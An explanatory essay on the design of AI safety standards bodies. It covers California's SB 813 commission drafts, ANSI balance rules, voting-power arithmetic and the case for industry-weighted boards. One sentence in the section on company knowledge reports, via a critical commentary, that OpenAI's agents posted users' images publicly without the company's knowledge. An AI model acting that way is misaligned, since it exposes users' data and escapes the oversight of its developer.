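# Who should write AI safety standards: board composition, industry influence and entrenchment

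## What AI safety standards are and who writes them now

An AI safety standard is a written criterion for how a developer must test, build or manage an AI system for it to count as acceptably safe. Engineers have long written such standards for boilers, and accountants for company books. AI safety standards are recent and still limited, and during 2026 legislatures, government agencies and AI companies all tried to write them or to decide who should. Any board, commission, agency, committee or private association that adopts such criteria is a standards body. Its membership matters because the members decide what a developer has to test, what result counts as a pass and what an outside auditor will later look for.

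### One test, from criterion to audit report

Public discussion often confuses laws, standards, evaluations and audits. The risk that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon can illustrate the differences. In an essay in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a certain computing threshold for this risk, along with cybersecurity, loss of control and automated AI research. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the essay in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a state bill on AI auditing. Nobody has settled what such a test would look like, so the details here are hypothetical.

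A law might forbid developers to release any model that gives substantial help to a person making a biological weapon, and set a fine for violations. An engineer testing a model would still need to know what to measure, including what the help should be compared with and whether the person receiving it is a graduate student or a novice.

The standard answers those questions. Suppose it requires a test in which people with no laboratory training plan the cultivation of a harmless stand-in organism, half of them using the model and the other half using an internet search engine. Experts who do not know which group a plan came from then judge whether it is workable. The model passes if its group's share of workable plans exceeds the search group's by less than 10 percentage points.

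An evaluation is a run of that test on a particular model, together with the result. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 12 succeed with the search engine while 19 succeed with the model. The difference is 7 points, so the model passes. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 17 points. If the drafters had required the upper end of the interval to stay below 10, the same model would fail on the same data. The drafters also have to choose whether participants use the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether they get an afternoon or a month. Any of these choices could change the result, but to an outsider they all look like technical details.

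An audit is a check by someone other than the developer on whether the developer did what the law or the standard requires. The auditor may never repeat the trial, but before signing a report she would want to know that the tested model is the one the developer released, that the recruits were novices, and that the developer did not run the trial three times and report the best result. Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in May 2026, would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an outside auditor every year. As of July 1, the governor had signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly committee, the auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation (in the example, perhaps nine recruits who turned out to hold biology degrees), and assess the developer's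 internal controls. It must also list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, set out the method and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

A dangerous model can still receive a clean report of this kind, because if the 10-point threshold was too lenient, an honest auditor will certify that the developer met it.

How much an audit covers depends on how the law is drafted, as California's SB 813 shows. In the June version of the bill, one kind of audit verified whether an AI system or model complied with state law. The version the governor signed on September 9, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance. Under the signed wording, an auditor is more likely to assess the company's procedures for biological testing than to judge the model itself.

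The same law defines an independent verification organisation (IVO). In general, an IVO is an outside assessor that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems or developers against standards. In California, it is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics for doing so. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the findings. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, also uses the term and would require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to retain a licensed IVO for checks twice a year.

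### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Most AI standards are voluntary, in that ignoring one does not by itself break the law. They gain force when other documents, such as laws or contracts, refer to them.

When a statute refers to standards that do not yet exist, whoever writes them first decides part of what the law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois bill is stricter and requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few of either exist for AI. Four business groups, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent"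 and lacked comprehensive standards.

European law uses a presumption of conformity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission asks private standards committees to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Most companies are likely to follow the standard, so this is probably the strongest of the routes short of compulsion.

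Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when they are based on a standard or a defined set of expectations. In early December 2026, the six companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration, agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters item that The Standard ran as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will write these standards themselves, and may hire auditors a month before the standards are in place.

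Buyers can impose a standard by contract. US federal agencies, for example, normally use a cloud service only if it has a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP. If a government bought only models that had passed the biological test, every company that wanted its business would have to pass, even if no general law required it.

The last route is through the courts. When someone sues a developer over an injury, the dispute often turns on whether the developer took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what careful companies do. How much weight that evidence should carry was in question throughout SB 813's passage. An early version, preserved in the bill history at CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model at the time of the injury. The injured person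 would have had to rebut that presumption, and the private certifier's standard would have come close to defining the developer's legal duty. Under the signed law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

### Kinds of standards body

A legislature can write the criteria into statute itself. It has the strongest democratic claim to write them, but it has the fewest technical staff and amends its laws slowly. Legislatures therefore tend to set the duty in law and leave the measurement of compliance to someone else.

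Often that someone is an agency, a part of the executive with permanent staff who answer to a minister, governor or president. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, evaluates models and develops voluntary guidance. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in an article that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the unit had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

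Executive Order 14409, which the president issued in June 2026, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for both setting a classified benchmark of cyber capability and deciding which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that one office holds both roles and that no outside expert can catch its errors. Outsiders also had little to check because the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

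The law defines each seat on an appointed commission, and a governor, a legislature or both choose the members. California nearly created one with seven members through SB 813, but amendments of August 24 removed it from the bill, along with an instruction for the state to write its own standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change in a letter to legislators. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields in which companies use AI.

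The Chamber preferred private standards organisations, which bring many volunteer experts together in specialised committees and adopt documents by consensus over several years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known. A joint committee of two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards, and national standards bodies nominate the experts who draft them.

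Unlike a private standards organisation, a self-regulatory organisation enforces its rules on its members. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to model a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, but without government oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. She relied on a report by the news site The Information that she had not independently verified.

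Advisory panels lend expertise to bodies that adopt standards but adopt none themselves. The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a broader Advisory Forum drawn from academia, civil society and industry, both with two-year terms. They advise the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

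Real arrangements mix these types. In Europe, a legislature wrote the duties, the European Commission requests the standards, private committees draft them, and an agency handles part of the enforcement with help from advisers.

### The main bodies in December 2026

Several of these bodies changed their name, leadership or powers within the year, so the last column gives the latest record for each row.

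| Body | Who writes | Who appoints | Does the output bind? | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Operations Agency | Agency staff, after consulting working groups | The governor appoints the agency's head | Only auditors who want IVO status; no developer has to hire one. Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | GovBuddy, text signed September 9, 2026 |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Its staff | The Commerce Department; the head of the parent institute is acting director | No | La Nación, November 2026 |
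| National Security Agency, under Executive Order 14409 | Its director, with other security officials | The president | No; developers take part voluntarily | Federation of American Scientists, October 9, 2026 |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Each company, for its own internal controls | The companies | No; voluntary commitments | The Standard, early December 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Commission staff; outside experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models | The European Commission | The code is voluntary; the AI Act's duties bind | AI Act, 2024; code, 2025 |
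| EU Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum | Their members, as advice | The European Commission; some EU agencies and standards bodies hold permanent Forum places | No | The Brussels Times, on the appointments |
| European standards committees (CEN and CENELEC) | Experts in a joint committee | National standards bodies | No, but a standard listed in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity | AI Act, 2024 |
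| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it | Not settled | Enforcement powers not set out; launch hoped for by early 2027 | Stan, September 28, 2026 |

In the American rows, hardly anything binds a developer. Where the output does bind someone, as in California, it binds the auditors.

### Four choices in designing a body

Anyone who sets up a standards body has to decide who gets seats on it, how much influence AI companies have over its work, how much discretion it has (the range of choices the law leaves to it), and how far to entrench it (make it harder to change or abolish than a body set up by an ordinary law). The right answer to each question depends on the answers to the others, but most of the public argument has been about seats.

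Who sits on the board matters more when the statute leaves more for the board to decide, as the biological test shows. If a statute fixes the 10-point threshold, the comparison group and the treatment of chance, a board full of company engineers decides little beyond the marking scheme, and their knowledge of the models helps without any drawback. If the statute requires only that a model be "acceptably safe", the same engineers choose the threshold that their employers must meet.

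Companies can influence AI safety standards without holding seats on a board. The dispute over seats ended when California dropped its commission, but the signed law requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Each applicant for IVO status also proposes the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, and may later earn its fees from the companies it assesses. Some of the opportunity for company influence has moved from board votes to consultation and payment, where it is harder to measure.

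Entrenchment makes the other design choices matter more, because it preserves the founders' mistakes along with their good decisions. CAISI had too little entrenchment. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, his successor resigned after a few months, and publication stopped. Legal protection for CAISI might have prevented some of this, but it would equally have protected a board that the companies had come to dominate. Narrowing the board's discretion would limit the damage such a board could do, but a threshold fixed in statute becomes outdated as models improve, and then somebody needs the power to revise it.

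## Seats, appointments and voting rules

A board's composition covers all the rules that determine who votes and how many votes a decision takes. Two boards with identical seats can behave very differently if a governor can dismiss one board's members at will, or if one board needs four of seven votes to adopt a standard and the other needs five.

### The elements of composition

Drafters usually start with interest categories, which are groups of members with the same stake in a standard. For the biological-weapons test, AI developers would form one category, since they face the consequences of failing it, and public-health officials might form another.

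The drafters also have to decide whether each member sits as a representative or as an independent expert. A representative speaks for the group that nominated her, so it would be unfair to call a trade-union nominee biased for arguing for workers. An independent expert is there to give her own judgement, so it matters a great deal who else pays her. A seat for "someone from academia" could be either kind, and a statute may not specify which.

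Whoever appoints a board's members can shape it without changing which groups get seats. A governor who must appoint a labour member, for example, can still choose a combative or a friendly one. How long that influence lasts depends on the rules for terms and removal. If a member serves at the governor's pleasure, the governor can remove her over any vote. If the governor can remove her only for cause, such as neglect of duty, she can vote against the governor's wishes and keep her seat. That protection weakens towards the end of a renewable term, when she needs the governor to reappoint her.

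A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a board to act, and a voting threshold is the number who must agree. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the US Supreme Court described the common-law default that applies when a statute sets no other rule. Under that default, a majority of the members makes a quorum, and a majority of that quorum can act. On a seven-member board, four members could meet and three of them could adopt a standard.

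The board's funding may come from taxes, from fees on the auditors it approves or from the companies it regulates, and a funder who can withdraw the money has some influence over the board. Conflict-of-interest rules cover the members' own finances. They can disqualify people before appointment, require a serving member to disclose an interest and sit out a vote, or bar a former member from certain jobs for a time.

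### ANSI's balance rules

The best-known American rule on interest categories comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI accredits private organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself, and approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations followed a set of procedures called the *Essential Requirements*. According to the bill file at CalMatters, TechNet, a technology trade association, urged California in 2025 to build on ANSI and ISO instead of setting up new bodies.

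ANSI's rules from the early 2020s require an accredited organisation to define its interest categories, consider at least three (producers, users and general interest), and seek balance among them in the group that votes. The historical criterion for balance is that no category holds more than one-third of the membership for safety standards, or a majority for other standards. ANSI revises these rules often, so anyone copying them into a statute should use the current edition.

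A group that exceeds the one-third limit has to look for members from other categories, but it can keep working if nobody comes forward, and an ANSI council can approve a different formula. A separate rule forbids dominance, which means using superior strength or representation to deny other viewpoints fair consideration. ANSI requires a test for dominance only when an affected party claims it in writing.

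The limit makes most sense alongside a voting rule that ANSI offers as an example, which requires more than half the group to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. In a group of 12 with four producers, a standard needs eight votes if everyone votes. The eight other members can supply them, so the producers cannot block the standard alone. But if one of those eight abstains, the standard still needs eight of the 11 votes cast, and the producers can block it because only seven other members are voting.

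A larger weakness is that the organisation defines its own categories. Suppose the group of 12 has four AI developers, four companies that build products on the developers' models, and four people from universities and charities. No category exceeds one-third, but companies hold two-thirds of the seats. The eight companies might well vote together on a standard that would make models more expensive.

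### How California's commission changed and disappeared

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, turned it into an AI bill with its first amendments on March 26, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Seven more sets of amendments followed, and several changed who would decide what counts as safe.

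Under the 2025 drafts, which had no commission, California's Attorney General would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Each applicant would have had to review its own board composition, funding sources and civil-society representation every year and report the findings to the Attorney General. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the scheme left industry out. A coalition of consumer and children's groups objected that it gave public authority to private bodies, and doubted that any existing organisation could qualify, except perhaps the bill's sponsor, Fathom. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025.

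McNerney's amendments of January 5, 2026 proposed a commission of eight members. Two needed a "comprehensive understanding" of AI, one in frontier models and the other apparently in small companies (the text refers to models or applications "that employ fewer than 100 employees"). Civil society, workers, research institutions and ethics had one seat each, and the Attorney General and the Director of Emergency Services held the other two. The governor would have chosen six members directly, and also appoints the Director of Emergency Services.

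This draft, which CalMatters preserves, had by far the strictest rules on the members themselves:

- No member could work for a developer or deployer of AI during the term.
- No member could own shares in a company that did significant AI development, except through a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund.
- Members served four-year terms, no more than two of them, and the authority that appointed a member could remove that member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
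- For a year after leaving, no member could work for an IVO or apply to become one.

The last rule had a gap, because a departing member would have had to wait a year to join an auditor but could have joined an AI developer immediately.

In June, McNerney rewrote the commission again, giving it seven members: one representative from an AI business with more than 100 workers, one from an AI business with fewer than 100, an academic who had researched AI safety, one representative each for civil society and workers, the president of the California Board of Accountancy, and the Attorney General. The governor would choose the first five. The new version dropped all the rules on members' employment, shares and later jobs. Some of this followed from the new seats, since a company's representative works for the company, but McNerney could have kept the rules for the other members.

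Under the January draft, the commission would have compared standards written by others and chosen the IVOs. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists recommendations, reports and a public registry among the commission's other duties. Under the June draft, the commission would have written the standards itself. The same amendments that gave members more power over AI companies also allowed them to own shares in those companies.

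McNerney stated alongside the 2025 drafts that "independent, third-party experts and academics" would create the standards. Legislative staff were still printing this statement in August 2026, although the bill had changed. His office's press release on the June plan, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, more accurately described a commission of AI industry experts, academics and public officials.

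Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, objected to the governor appointing five members. According to the Assembly committee, it wanted the legislature to choose a "meaningful share" of the members so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly appoint the civil-society member and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the workers' member. But the same package of changes replaced the president of the Board of Accountancy with a practising accountant appointed by the governor. The governor would therefore appoint four members instead of five, still a majority of the seven seats.

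| | January 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight | Seven | Seven | No commission |
| Company representatives | None | Two | Two | No seats; engineers from competing companies join working groups |
| Governor's direct choices | Six | Five | Four | Head of the agency |
| Legislature's choices | None | None | Two | None |
| Members' jobs and shares | Strict limits | No rule | No rule | No rule for working groups |
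| Removal of members | For cause | No rule | No rule | Not applicable |
| Quorum and threshold | No rule | No rule | No rule | Not applicable |

McNerney cut the commission himself, through author's amendments on August 24. His reasons are uncertain. The Senate's final floor analysis mentions only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the agency and the IVOs. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the signing announcement from McNerney's office, does not mention the commission.

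Cost is one plausible reason for removing the commission. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the plan to cost the state's general fund an unknown amount each year, probably tens of millions of dollars. On August 5, the committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills, and it released the bill on August 13. McNerney removed the commission eleven days later. Most of the estimated cost came from turning the working groups' advice into standards, which would have required hired AI experts, new staff and a formal rule-making process. The seven part-time members would have cost little. The estimate therefore explains why McNerney removed the duty to write standards better than it explains why he removed the seats, although a commission with no standards to write would have had little to vote on.

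Business groups also opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission's expertise and procedure, and in response the Assembly committee's staff suggested in July that McNerney fold the commission more fully into its host agency or rely on working groups. The signed law does something close to both. Nine organisations, including TechNet and the Chamber, opposed the January draft, according to the Senate floor analysis. By August 30 the Senate's list had only one opponent, BSA. Some of the others may not have written again, so the shorter list is weak evidence that they had dropped their opposition.

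A third possibility is that McNerney did not care much about having a commission of his own. Since June, the bill had provided that the e-Safety Advisory Commission, proposed in another bill, would take over the work if the legislature created it. These explanations could all be true, and the public record does not show which mattered most.

The signed law requires the Government Operations Agency to consult "as appropriate with any of" a long list of parties, which groups consumer, labour and civil-society organisations in a single entry. Workers and civil society each had a guaranteed seat in July, but by September the agency could decide whether to consult them. The text in GovBuddy sets no number of participants for the working groups and gives them no vote.

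### Counting voting power

A group of board members who always vote together usually has more influence than its share of seats, which for two seats out of seven is 29%. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure this in 1954.

Suppose the board is voting on the 10-point threshold for the biological test and needs four votes to adopt it. Suppose also that members join the supporters one at a time, in random order. The member who brings the total to four is pivotal, because the proposal passes only once she joins. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. The calculation treats members who always vote together as one player with several votes.

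When two industry members vote as a bloc and five others vote separately, there are six players, who can join in 720 possible orders. The bloc is equally likely to come in any of the six places. Its two votes carry the proposal if two or three members have joined before it. If fewer have joined, its votes are not enough, and if more have joined, the proposal has already passed. The bloc is pivotal in two places out of six, or 240 orders out of 720, so its index is 1/3.

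With three industry seats, there are five players and 120 orders. The bloc is pivotal when one, two or three others have joined before it. These are three of its five possible places, or 72 orders, so the index is 3/5. With four seats, the three remaining members cannot reach four votes, so the bloc is pivotal in all 24 orders and has all the power.

| Seats in the bloc | Share of seats | Index if four votes are needed | Index if five votes are needed |
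|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 43% | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 57% | 1 | 3/4 |

Moving from two seats to three almost doubles the bloc's power, although the companies still lack a majority. Each of the four other members then has 1/10 of the power, less than the 1/7 she would have if everybody voted separately. ANSI's one-third limit happens to bar any single category from holding that third seat, since one-third of seven is 2.33.

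A five-vote threshold stops an industry bloc of four from adopting standards alone, but it gives a bloc of three a veto, because the other members have only four votes between them. Under a simple majority, those four could have adopted the standard over the companies' objections. The index stays at 3/5 in both cases because the bloc's extra power to block exactly offsets its reduced power to pass. How useful the veto is depends on what happens when the board adopts nothing. Blocking suits developers if they may release models without a standard, but if the law forbids release until a standard exists, blocking hurts them and they will want the board to agree on something.

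Attendance also affects voting power. None of SB 813's drafts set a quorum for the commission. If the common-law default had applied and only four members had attended a meeting, three votes would have been enough. Two industry members at that meeting would have had a power index of 2/3, double their power on the full board. Companies can pay their representatives to attend every meeting, while a charity's nominee may have another job that makes attending harder. The January draft offered members $100 a day.

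By the same calculation, if the governor's appointees had voted as a bloc, he would have had all the power on a seven-member board under simple majority. This holds for both the five seats he had in June and the four he had after Encode's objection. The amendment would have made a real difference only if the bill had also required five votes.

These results assume that every order of joining is equally likely. A rival measure, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, assumes instead that each of the other members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. With a three-seat bloc, the four other members can vote in 16 ways, and the bloc's choice settles the result in 14 of them. A two-seat bloc settles the result in 20 of 32. On Banzhaf's assumptions, then, even a two-seat bloc decides most votes, so its index of 1/3 should not be too reassuring.

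Neither measure includes persuasion or control of the agenda. One engineer who knows how a model behaves may change three colleagues' minds before the vote, but her score on the index would still be 1/7. Suppose most members would like a threshold of 5 points but would accept 15 rather than have no standard. If a drafting group run by company staff brings only the 15-point version to a vote, the board will adopt the version the companies preferred, even if the companies cast no votes.

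The calculation also assumes that companies vote together. They may not, in which case it overstates their power. A large developer might welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals cannot afford, and the June draft made such a split more likely by giving larger and smaller businesses separate seats. Companies also disagreed about SB 813 itself. Anthropic supported the final version, arguing that expert outsiders should "check the homework" of developers, while BSA called a separate state framework premature.

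### Hard cases

These calculations all assume that each member has been classified as industry or non-industry, but some of the people most likely to serve on an AI board are hard to classify.

The June version had no rule on funding, so a professor of AI safety whose laboratory runs on a grant from an AI company would have qualified for the academic seat. The January draft required members to remain free from "undue influence" from the industry but did not define the term, and its specific bans covered jobs and shares, not grants. A one-off gift to a university gives the company less influence over the professor than an annual grant that pays her students' salaries. If she tends to side with the two business members, their bloc has three seats and its index rises from 1/3 to 3/5. Drafters could set a limit, for example by counting a member as industry if companies supply more than a tenth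 of her research budget. Any such limit is arbitrary, but applicants can check whether they exceed it.

Suppose a former employee of an AI developer left two years ago and still holds shares. She may understand the company's testing better than anyone else on the board, but she would profit from a lenient standard. The January draft would have required her to sell her shares. If the company is private, she may need its permission to sell, which would give the developer some say over whether she could serve. Once she had sold, she could have joined the commission immediately, because the draft imposed a waiting period only on people leaving it.

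The July version nearly required a conflict of interest. Its accountancy seat was for a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience of assurance work on AI and technology systems. The natural candidates have AI companies as clients. An auditor gains from standards that demand more auditing, which the companies may resist, but she also wants the companies to hire her. She doesn't fit well in either group, so a separate category would be more accurate. If she sits out votes that affect her clients and the board still needs four votes, industry gains influence, as the voting power index of a two-seat industry bloc rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

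The August 24 text of McNerney's standard for IVOs said that an IVO could have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The amendments of August 26 removed the word "financial" and added permission for IVOs to accept payment at market rates.

Companies that use AI without building it are the hardest to classify. The June draft opened both business seats to any firm that "develops or deploys" AI, so the governor could have appointed a hospital group and a supermarket chain, leaving AI developers without a seat. When the board votes on a test of whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, the hospital group is a customer and probably wants the developer to be strict. When the board votes on how hospitals must monitor AI after installing it, the same group is the regulated party. A fixed label will be wrong for one of these votes, which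 is a reason to classify members separately for each standard rather than once for a whole term.

The January draft went to the other extreme and barred anyone employed by a deployer. It defined a deployer as any person or entity that "implements, integrates, or makes operational" an AI model or application in California. Read literally, that includes a university that uses an AI system to answer students' questions, so the ban could have disqualified the professors for whom the research seat was intended.

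## The case for giving AI companies most of the seats

California's January draft would have kept anyone who worked for an AI company off the board. An industry-weighted board is the other extreme. People whom the regulated companies employ, fund or nominate hold a majority of its votes, or enough to block a decision. The argument for such a board is that these people know the systems best.

Few people argue openly for a company majority. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, started the companies' current effort to set up a standards body, and even he wants most of its board to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But the usual arguments for company influence, put together, make a case with five premises:

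1. Developers know more than anyone else about how their systems work and fail.
2. They hold the models, the computing power and much of the staff that testing needs.
3. Rules they help to write are workable, and companies obey them more readily.
4. A private body can adopt and revise rules faster than a legislature.
5. The industry can pay for it.

All five arguments are reasons to involve AI companies, which a board can do by taking their advice, charging them fees or giving them a minority of seats. They justify giving companies most of the votes only if a board would otherwise lose the benefits of involving them.

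### Knowledge and the right to vote

A developer's engineers have worked with a model for months before anyone else sees it. In the biological-weapons test, they could tell a board that novices need more than an afternoon to learn to use the model well, so a short trial would understate the danger. Few outsiders could say this with confidence. Two former government AI officials and a colleague write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the expertise needed to test such models has increasingly moved into the private sector.

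But the engineers' knowledge has gaps. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, concedes that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central commentary hostile to the large developers, says OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. Biological tests also require people who know how hard it is to grow a pathogen, and most of them do not work for AI companies.

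The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that seven commissioners could not master every field in which companies use AI. This is surely right, but it applies to any small board, including one full of engineers. Four employees of AI developers would know a lot about language models but very little about how a hospital monitors its patients. The Chamber's argument supports the specialised committees it wanted, but it doesn't settle who should vote on the committees' drafts.

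Even if company engineers did know more than anyone else about everything on the agenda, it might not follow that they should decide it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows more than her patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient still decides whether to have it. In the biological test, the engineers' answer should count for a lot on the factual question of whether users can get round a safeguard within a month. But whether the public should tolerate up to 10 extra workable plans per hundred novices is a judgement about risks to people who never agreed to them, and training models does not make anyone better at that judgement. On this view, expertise gives the companies a right to advise, but someone else should vote on the threshold.

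Defenders of company votes reasonably reply that a board unable to follow the technical argument will either ignore its company advisers or accept whatever they say. If it accepts everything, the companies decide anyway, without the disclosure rules that could bind a voting member. The two kinds of question are also hard to separate in practice, as the choice of a comparison group shows.

This reply justifies some company seats but not a majority. One or two members could make sure that the board hears the argument and could answer questions about it. A majority matters only when the other members have heard the argument and still disagree. A defender of a company majority could answer that the engineers are more likely to be right in such cases. That depends on whether their greater knowledge outweighs the bias from their employers' interests.

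### Models, computing power and staff

Testing a model requires access to it, which companies currently grant at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. A board that annoyed the companies could lose that access, and giving them most of the seats would be one way to keep them cooperative.

A legislature could instead require AI companies to give evaluators access, as banks must give their examiners access to records. The companies have also offered access without asking for votes in return. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These promises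 are voluntary, and a company might withdraw access after an embarrassing evaluation.

Staff are harder to obtain by law. ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt whether CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the expertise and money to examine the most advanced models. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). These problems and its small budget make CAISI the best evidence for the second premise. But CAISI's weakness is partly a political choice, since Britain funds its counterpart far more generously.

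Under Hassabis's own plan, this premise would also hold only for a time. He expects the standards body to consult the companies on its tests at first, and later to write its own "held-out" tests, which developers cannot see in advance and so cannot train their models to pass. If company employees held most seats on the board that approved those tests, keeping the tests from the companies would be hard.

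### Workable rules and willing companies

Outsiders can easily write a rule that nobody can follow. Hassabis proposes that developers submit models up to 30 days before release. If the biological test gave each participant a month with the model, the trial alone would fill that period, leaving no time to recruit 200 novices or judge their plans. A company engineer would notice the problem at once, but she would also notice it in a public consultation, so this part of the premise requires only that the board publish its drafts and read the replies.

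The claim about obedience rests on psychology. People do tend to accept decisions more readily when they have had a say in them, but they can have a say without having control. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work goals for 179 students. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke when it could no longer change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because the subjects were students and thinking a procedure fair is different from complying with its result. Still, it suggests that consulting companies could produce much of the goodwill that the premise attributes to giving them votes.

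A high compliance rate can also mean that a rule requires very little. If companies set the threshold in the biological test at 30 points instead of 10, nearly every model would pass and the rule would appear to work perfectly.

### Speed and money

SB 813 took more than 18 months to become law, and California's criteria for auditors are not due until 2028. The three companies began discussing a standards body in July 2026 and hoped to open it by early 2027. The private route is faster in this comparison, but ISO is also private, and its committees take several years to produce a document. A private body is fast when it has few members and short procedures, and it could have both even if most of its board members were independent.

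Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026, a federal export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reported that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It shows that rules need to be in place before an emergency, whoever writes them.

Hassabis argues that most of the funding would probably have to come from industry, because the body needs world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The article proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not fund the people who define "safe" and "tested".

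This may be stricter than necessary. A fee fixed by law gives a company less influence than a donation it can withdraw, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products since 1992 without getting a vote on approvals. But under either arrangement, payment can be separated from votes, so the fifth premise has little bearing on who should get seats.

The premises therefore support a substantial role for the companies and perhaps a few seats. They support giving them a majority only if the alternative is no functioning body, which is roughly the situation the three companies say they faced in September.

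### From Hassabis's proposal to the planned authority

In a proposal published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. The body would use benchmark scores to define which models count as "frontier" and revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the US market. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

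Axios reported that the independent majority on the board would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The essay itself specifies only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The number of seats and who would fill them are left open. If the companies nominated the experts, the board would be weighted toward industry, however eminent its members were.

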